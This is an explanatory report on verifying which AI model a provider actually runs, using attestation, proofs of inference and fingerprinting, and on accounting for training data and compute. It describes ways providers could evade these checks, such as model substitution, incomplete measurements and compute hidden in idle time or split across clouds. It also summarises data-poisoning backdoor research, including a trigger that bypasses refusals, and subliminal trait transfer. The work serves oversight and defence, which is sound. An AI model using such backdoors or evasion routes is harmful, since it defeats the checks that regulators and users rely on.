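Jewitt and colleagues think the websites' design explains part of the difference. GitHub, where developers share application code, makes a separate licence file a normal part of a project. On Hugging Face, developers usually just name the licence in the model's description.

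Hugging Face has let developers sign their uploads with their own keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing the keys takes effort. Sigstore proposes building signing into model-training software, so that saving a model would also sign it. This would make hashes and signatures much more common, but developers would still have to add the test results themselves.

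## How can an outsider check that the running system is the evaluated one?

A hospital can use a signed record to see which configuration passed a safety test, but the provider could still attach that configuration's hash to answers from a different model. To rule that out, the hospital needs evidence that the provider cannot fake.

An outsider can check that the running system is the evaluated one in three main ways. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of the software and weights it loaded. With a proof of inference, the provider supplies a mathematical proof that particular weights produced an answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. With behavioural fingerprinting, the outsider asks the service ordinary questions and compares its answers with those of the evaluated model.

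| | Hardware attestation | Proof of inference | Behavioural fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | The stored answers of the evaluated model, and that the provider does not recognise the test questions |
| What it shows | A genuine chip loaded this software, these weights and these settings | These weights produced this answer from this input | The answers look like, or unlike, those of the evaluated model |
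| Main cost | Special hardware and engineering | Tens of times the computation of the answer itself | Anything from a few queries to thousands |
| Provider's help | Necessary | Necessary | Unnecessary |

### From the chip's measurement to a signed answer

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the steps of attestation for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The same steps would work for the hospital.

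Before the service starts, the agency publishes a manifest listing the hashes of the approved weights, prompt, scoring rules and software. The manifest goes into a public log, so nobody can later change the approved configuration unnoticed.

When the server starts, the TEE hashes each component and folds the result into a running value:

*m*ₖ = *H*(*m*ₖ₋₁ ∘ *H*(*c*ₖ))

Here *c*ₖ is the *k*th component, *m*ₖ is the value so far, *H* again stands for hashing, and ∘ for joining values end to end. The last value is called the measurement. Replacing one component or loading the same components in another order changes the measurement.

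The chip signs the measurement with a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. The signed report also contains a random number that the hospital has just sent, so that the provider can't replay a report from last month, when the right model was still running. The hospital's software checks that the signature was made with a key the manufacturer certified, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the manifest.

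So far the hospital knows what one machine loaded, but the answers it receives could still come from another machine. To rule this out, the TEE creates a new signing key for the session, and the attestation report certifies that key. The private half of the key never leaves the TEE, so an answer with a valid signature must have come from the measured software, as long as the TEE is secure.

This check also works against concealed updates. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that imitating the old model's answers does not help a provider pass, because the check concerns the configuration.

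*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses services of this kind that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run in production. These companies want to convince users that nobody can read their prompts, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems. According to Bicakci, Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt for its confidential AI service. A hospital would still need a safety evaluation that names those versions.

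### Running the safety test inside the TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to connect the evaluation to the running service. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train on them. Each party checks the TEE's attestation, then sends its files encrypted. The TEE decrypts them, runs the test and releases only an overall score. It also signs and publishes a log record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

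Later, a user connects to a TEE that has downloaded this record. The TEE loads only weights whose hash matches the one in the record. It returns an attestation with each answer, linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer turns out to be harmful, the user can show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These TEEs had no GPU and little memory, so they stored the weights in four-bit format. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. Speed and cost are per token (a word or part of a word).

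| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores, in a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| One GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10% but roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The audit cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run, mostly because ordinary processors are slow at this work. (The paper reports 21.7 times, which matches the run without a TEE.) Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one. Even a large overhead may be acceptable for an audit, which happens once per configuration, whereas a service would incur it on every answer.

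Because of the memory limit, a developer might audit a compressed copy of its model and deploy the full version. The protocol lets a TEE certify that the copy came from the original, but the two can score differently. On the general knowledge test, the compressed model in the TEE got 51.4% right, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. An audit of the compressed copy could therefore miss dangerous skills that the deployed model has.

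The test also has to be a program that both sides approve in advance. This works better for a fixed set of questions than for an expert who tries one attack, studies the answer and invents another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust may be better for such open-ended work.

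TikTok describes a similar system, ManaTEE, that runs a widely used set of benchmarks on a private model inside a TEE. *Cove*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that earlier projects built a custom protocol for each kind of audit and had to establish trust again whenever the setup changed.

### What the measurement has to cover

An outsider who measured only the weights could not distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1. The manifest therefore also needs to list the prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the tools, the routing rules and the inference settings.

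The measurement must cover the settings that the operator supplies at launch as well as the files. If one of those settings can switch off a filter and the measurement leaves it out, the measurement will match the manifest whether the filter is on or off. Gloria Z considers gaps like this perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an attacker who finds one does not need to break any cryptography. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized incomplete measurements.

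The system can also change after launch, because someone who breaks into the operating system could replace a program that the TEE has already measured. Tinfoil reduces this risk with a small program that runs first, enforces a measured configuration file, and collects separate attestations from the GPUs. Gloria Z also recommends removing everything the service does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

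Tools are harder to verify because they often reach outside the TEE. Gloria Z gives the example of a bot that runs in a TEE but sends its prompts to Claude through Anthropic's API. The attestation covers the bot's software but not the model that answers. A reseller could exploit this by attesting to a legitimate-looking program that forwards every question to a cheaper model elsewhere. Even when a search tool works as intended, the TEE can measure the code that fetches web pages but can't measure in advance what those pages will contain.

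A matching hash shows that the approved program is running, but that program may have a bug or a deliberate loophole, so someone must also read its code. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest when the organisation that runs the system also maintains the manifest, and prefers that an independent body hold it.

An attestation also covers only one deployment. The same machine could run a second deployment with an untested model and no filter. A hospital need not worry about this if its software checks the attestation in every session and rejects unsigned answers. But it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether the company serves the untested model to anyone.

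### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports for software that never ran. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot inspect how manufacturers design chips and handle these keys.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened some attestation hardware. Manufacturers designed TEEs mainly to resist hostile software. Locked cages and cameras may be enough to stop a dishonest employee, but they offer less protection when the suspect owns the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem.

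Scher and Thiergart assess attestation with such attackers in mind. In their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, they imagine countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty. They propose that a TEE hash the weights and code at evaluation and again at deployment. A verifier could also connect the model to its training by rerunning part of the training and comparing the final hash.

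They rate the feasibility of this "same model" proof as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years. They considered the problem solved in principle and the technology very close to ready for production in late 2024, but they were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or new ones would be needed. The commercial services that Gloria Z describes support their optimism about the technology. Those services don't settle the question about chips, because a company that wants to reassure its customers is a much weaker opponent than a government that wants to cheat.

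Without TEEs, a developer could rent computers from an independent company that checks the hash. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes this for models trained on data from a public trust. The trust would send the hash of the approved weights to the hosting company, which would compare it with the hash of the weights the developer installs. This is cheap but does not work for a developer that owns its data centres.

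### Checking a computation without repeating it

Suppose a laboratory wants to prove that its model, whose weights are secret, refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, and outsiders trust neither the laboratory nor a chip maker. The laboratory publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince outsiders that the committed weights produced those answers, without revealing the weights.

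An old trick for checking multiplication shows how this is possible. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes 125 billion small multiplications. Instead, a checker can pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

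*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only 75 million. If *C* contains an error, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the cheat did not know *r* when choosing the false entries. Proof systems apply related random checks to every step of the model and use commitments so the checker does not need to hold *A* and *B*.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this idea to evaluations. Their software converts a model into a set of equations, runs it on a benchmark and proves each answer separately. The proofs all contain the same hash of the weights, so anyone can check them and add up the score. The team demonstrated this on image classifiers and other small models, including a GPT-2-style language model. Language models required especially heavy computation because every token needed its own proof.

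A proven score shows only that the laboratory has a model that passes. To show that customers get the same model, the laboratory must also prove that some of the service's answers came from a model with the same hash. South and colleagues suggest sending the answer at once and the proof later, or proving only the answers that customers challenge. If the laboratory secretly uses another model for 5% of requests, 100 random challenges will catch it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Random challenges would probably miss a substitution aimed at a single user.

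### How long a proof takes

Proofs have become much faster, although the times are hard to compare because the systems use different hardware and prove different things. The GPT-2 figures in the table's second row come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and the zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The rest come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

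| Proof system | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| DeepProve, measured in 2026 | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, with 16 tokens of text | 104, 222 and 526 seconds, on ordinary processors |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, on an ordinary processor |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, with 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, on one GPU |
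| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, with 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per text on one GPU, averaged over a batch of 24 |

Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. In November 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* had already applied a proof system to another very large open model, DeepSeek-V3, but described the work as computationally intensive on ordinary processors. In April 2026, Bicakci still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive, which now looks too pessimistic for occasional checks.

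Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving the answers to 1,000 test questions of this length would cost about $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. A laboratory could easily afford that once per release, but proving every answer of a busy service would be much harder, since each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer.

These systems also change the model they prove. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that rounding differences between machines don't change the result. On a standard text, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. For two related models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proof about the whole-number version does not cover the original, so the laboratory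 would need to safety-test and serve the whole-number version.

Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Anthropic's FlashProve normally proves only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. It can also check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but would accept a reply the provider had cut short. This description comes from Solberg, who built Sable. He acknowledges that FlashProve has smaller proofs, hides the weights and covers a much larger model.

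A proof also covers only what its statement includes. If the provider runs a separate filter, it would have to prove the filter's decisions as well. If the provider adds a secret system prompt, the statement has to include a commitment to that prompt, and the evaluation record has to contain the same commitment.

A much faster approach is to check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, compared with more than six minutes to produce a zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B. However, the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes, and it includes the weights along the chosen path, so the provider gives up some secrecy.

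### Recognising a model by its answers

An outsider can use behavioural fingerprinting without the provider's help. Suppose that during an evaluation in March, a tester asked the model 100 times to name a fruit, and it said "apple" 60 times. In May she asks the service the same question 100 times and gets "apple" 40 times. The model may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

She can repeatedly shuffle all 200 answers together and split them into two groups of 100. If nothing has changed, the real result should look like one of these random splits. A gap of 20 or more occurs in fewer than 1% of them, so she has good evidence of a change. This is called a two-sample test. Practical versions use many prompts and compare whole answers, but the reasoning is the same.

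Small changes are much harder to detect. If the true share of "apple" answers had fallen only from 60% to 55%, a test with 100 answers from each month and the common 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 answers from each month. At the same false-alarm rate, a daily check of an unchanged service would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

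In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin formulated this problem as Model Equality Testing, which compares an API's answers with a reference distribution, the range of answers the genuine model gives. Another method, LLMmap, tries to identify which known model is answering. Ristea and Mavroudis report that it tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions.

Even a test that is 95% accurate can mislead when substitution is rare. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 services, of which 20 have swapped the model. If the test is right 95% of the time whether or not the model was swapped, it would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Most of the flagged services would not have swapped the model, so a failed test is a reason to investigate further.

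Tests that recognise large swaps may fail on small ones. In 2025, Cai and colleagues studied model substitution, including by providers trying to avoid detection. According to Ristea and Mavroudis's summary, they concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. Zhu and colleagues proposed a test the same year that compares ranks and is meant to resist such evasion. Ristea and Mavroudis doubt that any set of questions can catch a provider that knows the questions and has tuned its model to pass.

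One proposal is to use two sets of questions. Anyone can repeat the test with the public set, while the auditor keeps a private set and changes it regularly. If answers to the public questions stay the same but answers to the private ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the test. The private questions must also look like ordinary traffic, so the auditor has to vary the accounts, locations and timing.

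Fingerprinting may also miss gradual drift. Most methods are designed to tell one model from another, so they average out small variations within each model and might miss a changed safety setting. A more sensitive test could flag harmless differences between servers. OpenAI's many system fingerprints may be a sign of such differences.

Unlike a hash of the weights, fingerprinting can detect changes to the prompt, filters or tools, because they all affect the answers customers receive. But it detects a change only if the change affects the answers to the questions asked. For example, questions about fruit won't reveal that a provider has removed its biology filter. Even when a test finds a change, it doesn't show which component caused it.

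### How well each method protects the model

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the weights stay encrypted in memory and outsiders see only their hash. But reviewers need to read the software around the model, which may contain trade secrets. Gloria Z considers it an open question how much of that software a company can withhold before the review loses its value. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips would let each reader choose which manufacturer to trust. It would also give thieves more targets, because breaking one TEE is enough to leak both the weights and the test questions.

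Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a model's weights from everyone, though South and colleagues note that their system still reveals the model's general architecture. Publishing a proof for every test answer also lets competitors train a copy of the model on those answers. An additional proof that reveals only the total score can prevent this, but it requires more computation.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends it for open models. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. Neither limit matters much for an evaluation of 1,000 questions, but a popular service that proved every answer could reach Sable's limit within a day.

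Fingerprinting requires only the access an ordinary customer has, but the tester also needs either her own copy of the evaluated model's weights or answers saved from the evaluation for comparison. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests comparing the probabilities that the evaluated and deployed models assign to each word, which is more sensitive than comparing text. It warns that developers may add noise to these probabilities to stop others from copying the model. According to the paper, an outside body could do little to verify the deployed model if only the developer holds the weights.

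Ristea and Mavroudis would use attestation for regulatory decisions, where the provider has both a motive to hide changes and a reason to cooperate. They would use fingerprinting to watch for drift between audits. A regulator could start fingerprinting immediately, but before it could use attestation, it would have to persuade or require companies to install the hardware and publish their manifests.

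## Does mass-balance accounting work for training data and compute?

Claims about training data and compute are often quantitative. A laboratory might report that it screened 99% of its training data, or that declared projects account for 99% of its available chip time. A mill makes similar claims about its flour, and an auditor can test them by adding up deliveries and sales. The value of such accounts as evidence of an AI model's safety depends on how much harm the other 1% could cause.

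### A dataset that is 99% screened

A dataset in which 99% of tokens have passed screening is like flour under controlled blending, where certified and uncertified material mix in a known proportion. The percentage would be a good guide to safety if bad documents did harm in proportion to their share of the data. Earlier research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, similarly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

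*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the two larger sizes on about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter (260 billion tokens for the largest) and the two smaller sizes on about 10, 20 or 40. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained every combination three times.

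Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish when it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it increased perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

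The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean data in their training sets.

If a developer screens 99% of 260 billion tokens, 2.6 billion remain unscreened, about 6,000 times the 420,000 tokens the attack needed. To leave fewer than 420,000 unscreened, the developer would have to screen more than 99.9998% of the data, and this percentage rises as datasets grow.

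The percentage still matters if the developer chooses the unscreened documents at random. With 1% unscreened and a perfect filter on the rest, an attacker who plants 250 documents would get only two or three through, and would need to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through. But if the unscreened 1% all comes from one web forum, the attacker can post all 250 documents there. A useful claim would therefore include the unscreened sources as well as their share of the total.

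Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, because they could measure it without further training. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage, but the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data.

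In the experiment most relevant to safety, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so a safety test that lacked it would not have revealed the attack. However, the attacker in this experiment could edit the fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of such access less than that of planting text on the public web. The experiments do not show that 250 web pages could make a finished commercial chatbot obey harmful requests.

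### Harmless-looking data from the wrong model

Screening can also fail when no individual document contains anything objectionable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a "student" model on the resulting lists, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

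*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extends the result to eight new kinds of training task. Students acquired the teacher's favourite animal in all eight, even after references to the trait were removed using fixed matching rules and GPT-4.1 as a judge. The paper also proposes a method for detecting and preventing the transfer without making the student worse at its task, so better screening may eventually catch some of these cases.

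A screener who read every list of numbers could truthfully report that the dataset was 100% screened, but reading the numbers may not reveal the risk, just as inspecting wheat may not reveal whether it is organic. To learn about the risk, a buyer would need to know which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it had received. A record of model-written data should therefore identify the teacher model's weights, its system prompt, and the base model it came from.

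The base model matters because the effect may depend on the teacher and student being closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families. The table shows how often Qwen displayed each animal preference before and after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with that preference.

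| Trait | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |

All three preferences became less common. If this result generalizes, a developer could check data records to see whether the teacher and student share a base model, and treat a match as a reason for extra testing. Matches are probably common when a laboratory trains a new version of a model on text from an older one.

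Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. The eight new tasks all used LoRA, so they don't show whether the effect occurs without it. The GPT results don't show this either, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle, citing two other studies. The transfer of a liking for cats is also weak evidence about how easily a dangerous habit would spread. Still, recording which model produced the data takes little effort, and nobody can reliably recover that information later by reading the data.

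### Tracing data to its source

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an auditor could check such records by picking documents at random and asking the developer to show where each came from. The developer could point to the document's position in a public dataset, have the supplier confirm the sale, or produce the program that generated it.

Each kind of evidence can fail. An attacker may have planted material in the public dataset, the supplier may be lying, and a program can generate malicious data. Baker and colleagues suggest using only fairly old public datasets. This would force an attacker to plan far ahead, but it would probably make the model less capable. Auditors could also compare the data's word frequencies with those of ordinary text, or use another AI model to look for anything suspicious.

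Accounting for data volume adds little to these checks because data is easy to copy and hide. At about four bytes per token, 260 billion tokens take up roughly one terabyte, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. Even if the declared records add up, a developer could have also trained on a hidden dataset.

Percentages work well for claims in which every document counts about equally. If a developer has paid the writers of 99% of its training text, the unpaid 1% is a small shortfall. But if it has screened 99% of the text for safety, nearly all of the harmful material could still be in the unscreened 1%.

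### Balancing the chips' time

Compute is easier to account for because it takes up space and electricity. Baker and colleagues compare it with other resources for AI and find that high-end chips stand out for being both specialised and physically large. The unit of account is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. For a cluster of chips over a year, the balance is

*A* = *T* + *I* + *O* + *S* + *R*

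where *A* is the available chip-hours, *T* is declared training, *I* is declared inference (running finished models for users), *O* is other work such as weather simulation, *S* is idle time, and *R* is the remainder that nobody has explained. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Its accounts might look like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training | 400 |
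| Declared inference | 340 |
| Other work | 36 |
| Idle time | 91 |
| Remainder | 9 |
| Available | 876 |

A remainder of about 1% would please most accountants. To see what someone could do with it, suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at most and achieves 40% of that in practice. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, the whole cluster could perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

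One per cent of this is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as 1,000 chips perform in a year or the whole cluster performs in less than four days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and imposes additional duties on its provider, including safety evaluations. If 1% of the compute is unaccounted for, it could therefore hide an entire training run above that threshold.

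To rule out such a run, auditors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the cluster's capacity, or more than 99.92% if the cluster were ten times as large. The threshold is small by industry standards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the cost of training at that threshold at roughly $7 million.

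Reported idle time could hide a training run even better. If the 91 million "idle" hours in the table were really spent on secret training at 40% utilisation, the run would total about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times the threshold. Auditors therefore need evidence that chips reported as idle were actually idle.

### Measuring what the chips did

Accounting for total compute starts with a register of chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until destruction, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster in secret. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres also record what their chips do. Inspectors would check these records, and the operator would then try to show that too few chip-hours were left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

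Chips could also count their own work. Existing AI chips have performance counters, but users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues describe secure meters that users cannot reset, combined with counters that can only go up and that keep their value when the power is off. Saving the value after every operation would be far too slow, so the chip could save it once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy to save it one last time if the power failed, so that an operator could not erase the record of up to an hour of work by cutting the power. The chip would sign each reading with its own secret key, and auditors would add up the readings from all the chips.

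For chips without such meters, auditors could measure electricity. The number of operations between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ is

*N* = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) d*t*

where *P* is the chip's power draw in watts and *e* is the number of operations it performs per joule of energy. If a chip draws 700 watts and performs 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, it performs about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ per second. The power draw is easy to measure, but the efficiency is not, because it depends on the type of calculation, how often the chip fetches data from memory, the cooling and even wear. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. This ordinary variation is at least as large as the remainder the auditors are looking for.

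Network data can show what kind of work the chips did. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data in characteristic patterns, so monitoring devices could record a random sample of this traffic to compare with the declared jobs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that operators could try to disguise a job by adding irrelevant calculations.

Auditors could also rerun random parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared jobs probably took place. Rerunning the work complements the meters, which measure how much work the chips did but not whether it was the declared work. The method resembles the proof-of-training-data method of Choi and colleagues, but here the auditor also wants to know how much of the cluster's time the job used.

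### How efficient was the declared work?

Even an auditor who knows the size of a declared job has to estimate how many chip-hours it needed. Utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90% of a chip's peak speed. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses the formula

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

Each chip in the example can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour at peak. A declared training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 347 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but 278 million at 50%. If a laboratory achieved 50% but convinced the auditors that it had achieved 40%, it could use the remaining 69 million chip-hours for secret work. That is enough for another 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 12 times the EU threshold.

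To prevent this, auditors could assume that every declared job ran as efficiently as practically achievable. But then an honest laboratory with inefficient software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such laboratories become more efficient, and checking whether the chips' power-use patterns match those expected from the declared jobs.

Estimates of a single training run are also too rough to expose a 1% discrepancy. Erben and colleagues describe two main methods, one based on hardware and the other on parameters. The first uses the chips, their speed and their hours of use. The second uses the model, with a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each training token. The results can differ by up to a factor of two even when reporting is honest, so Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance.

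Compute accounts would also miss a short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters on ten million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one chip in the example could do in 20 minutes.

Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for larger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. They think states could eventually verify rules on this scale, but that methods based on chips and sensors will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of development. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, some of whom would probably know about an undeclared training run.

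### Counting duplicated work

Chips often perform the same calculation twice. During training, recomputing an intermediate result can be faster than fetching it from memory. If a job requires 100 units of unique work and repeats 25, the meters record 125. A laboratory that repeated 25 units but claimed 40 could use the other 15 for something else.

Baker and colleagues propose a cap on the ratio of total to unique operations. The strictest cap, 1, would ban repetition but make training much less efficient. The cap would be easier to apply to inference, which normally involves no such repetition.

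A dishonest laboratory could also overstate the work it declares. It might run an experiment once, report it twice, and use the spare hours for a secret job. Auditors can look for near-identical entries and expect laboratories to reuse stored results in most cases. The laboratory might also submit a program padded with useless calculations that it never ran, which Baker and colleagues consider harder to detect than duplication. Auditors could search the code for calculations that do not affect the result, and check whether the finished model is about as capable as its declared compute would suggest.

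A laboratory might claim that it ran inference on a large model to produce answers that it actually predicted using less compute. Auditors can ask for the model's intermediate calculations as well as its answers, and try to reproduce both.

Small gaps in different accounts can add up to a large one. A developer could hide 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a known cluster and do the same amount of work in a secret one. Each part is below an overall limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin, for example by setting the limit for each account at half the overall limit.

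### Which compute belongs to a model?

The balance for a cluster includes everything the chips did, but to apply a legal threshold, regulators need to know how much compute went into one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for calculating a model's compute and cost.

| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
| Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer spends on a project | Developers cannot leave out failed runs or preparatory work |
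| Exclude open models and datasets obtained free from others | Their true cost is often unknown, and anyone can use them |
| Exclude work that only reduces risks to society | Developers should not have a reason to skimp on safety |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures are sometimes unavailable |
| Require itemised reports | Auditors can check the estimates and exemptions |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Reducing one can increase the other |
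| Update the rules regularly | Technology changes quickly |

DeepSeek-V3 illustrates what a narrow count can miss. Its developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs were used to help train V3.

Other proposals would include less compute in the total. Casper and colleagues criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would exclude recomputed operations and abandoned versions of a model. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's weights, with specific exceptions. They regard generating synthetic training data as a separate activity, closer to creating a dataset, partly because the compute it uses is hard to attribute. A training example chosen as the best of 100 generated answers looks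 like one chosen from ten, but took ten times as much compute to produce. UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset, was made using 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute.

Neither definition suits the cluster's balance, because safety testing occupies chips even if it doesn't count towards a model's legal total. If the laboratory left testing out of the cluster's accounts, those chip-hours would end up in the unexplained remainder. Exemptions also give developers a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work, so Casper and colleagues want an auditable justification for each one.

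### Staying below a threshold by dividing the work

A developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by renting a third of the compute from each of three cloud companies. Each company could truthfully report providing 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues list this as a way to evade checks based on cloud companies' records. These records also give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer may have used some of the rented compute for other purposes.

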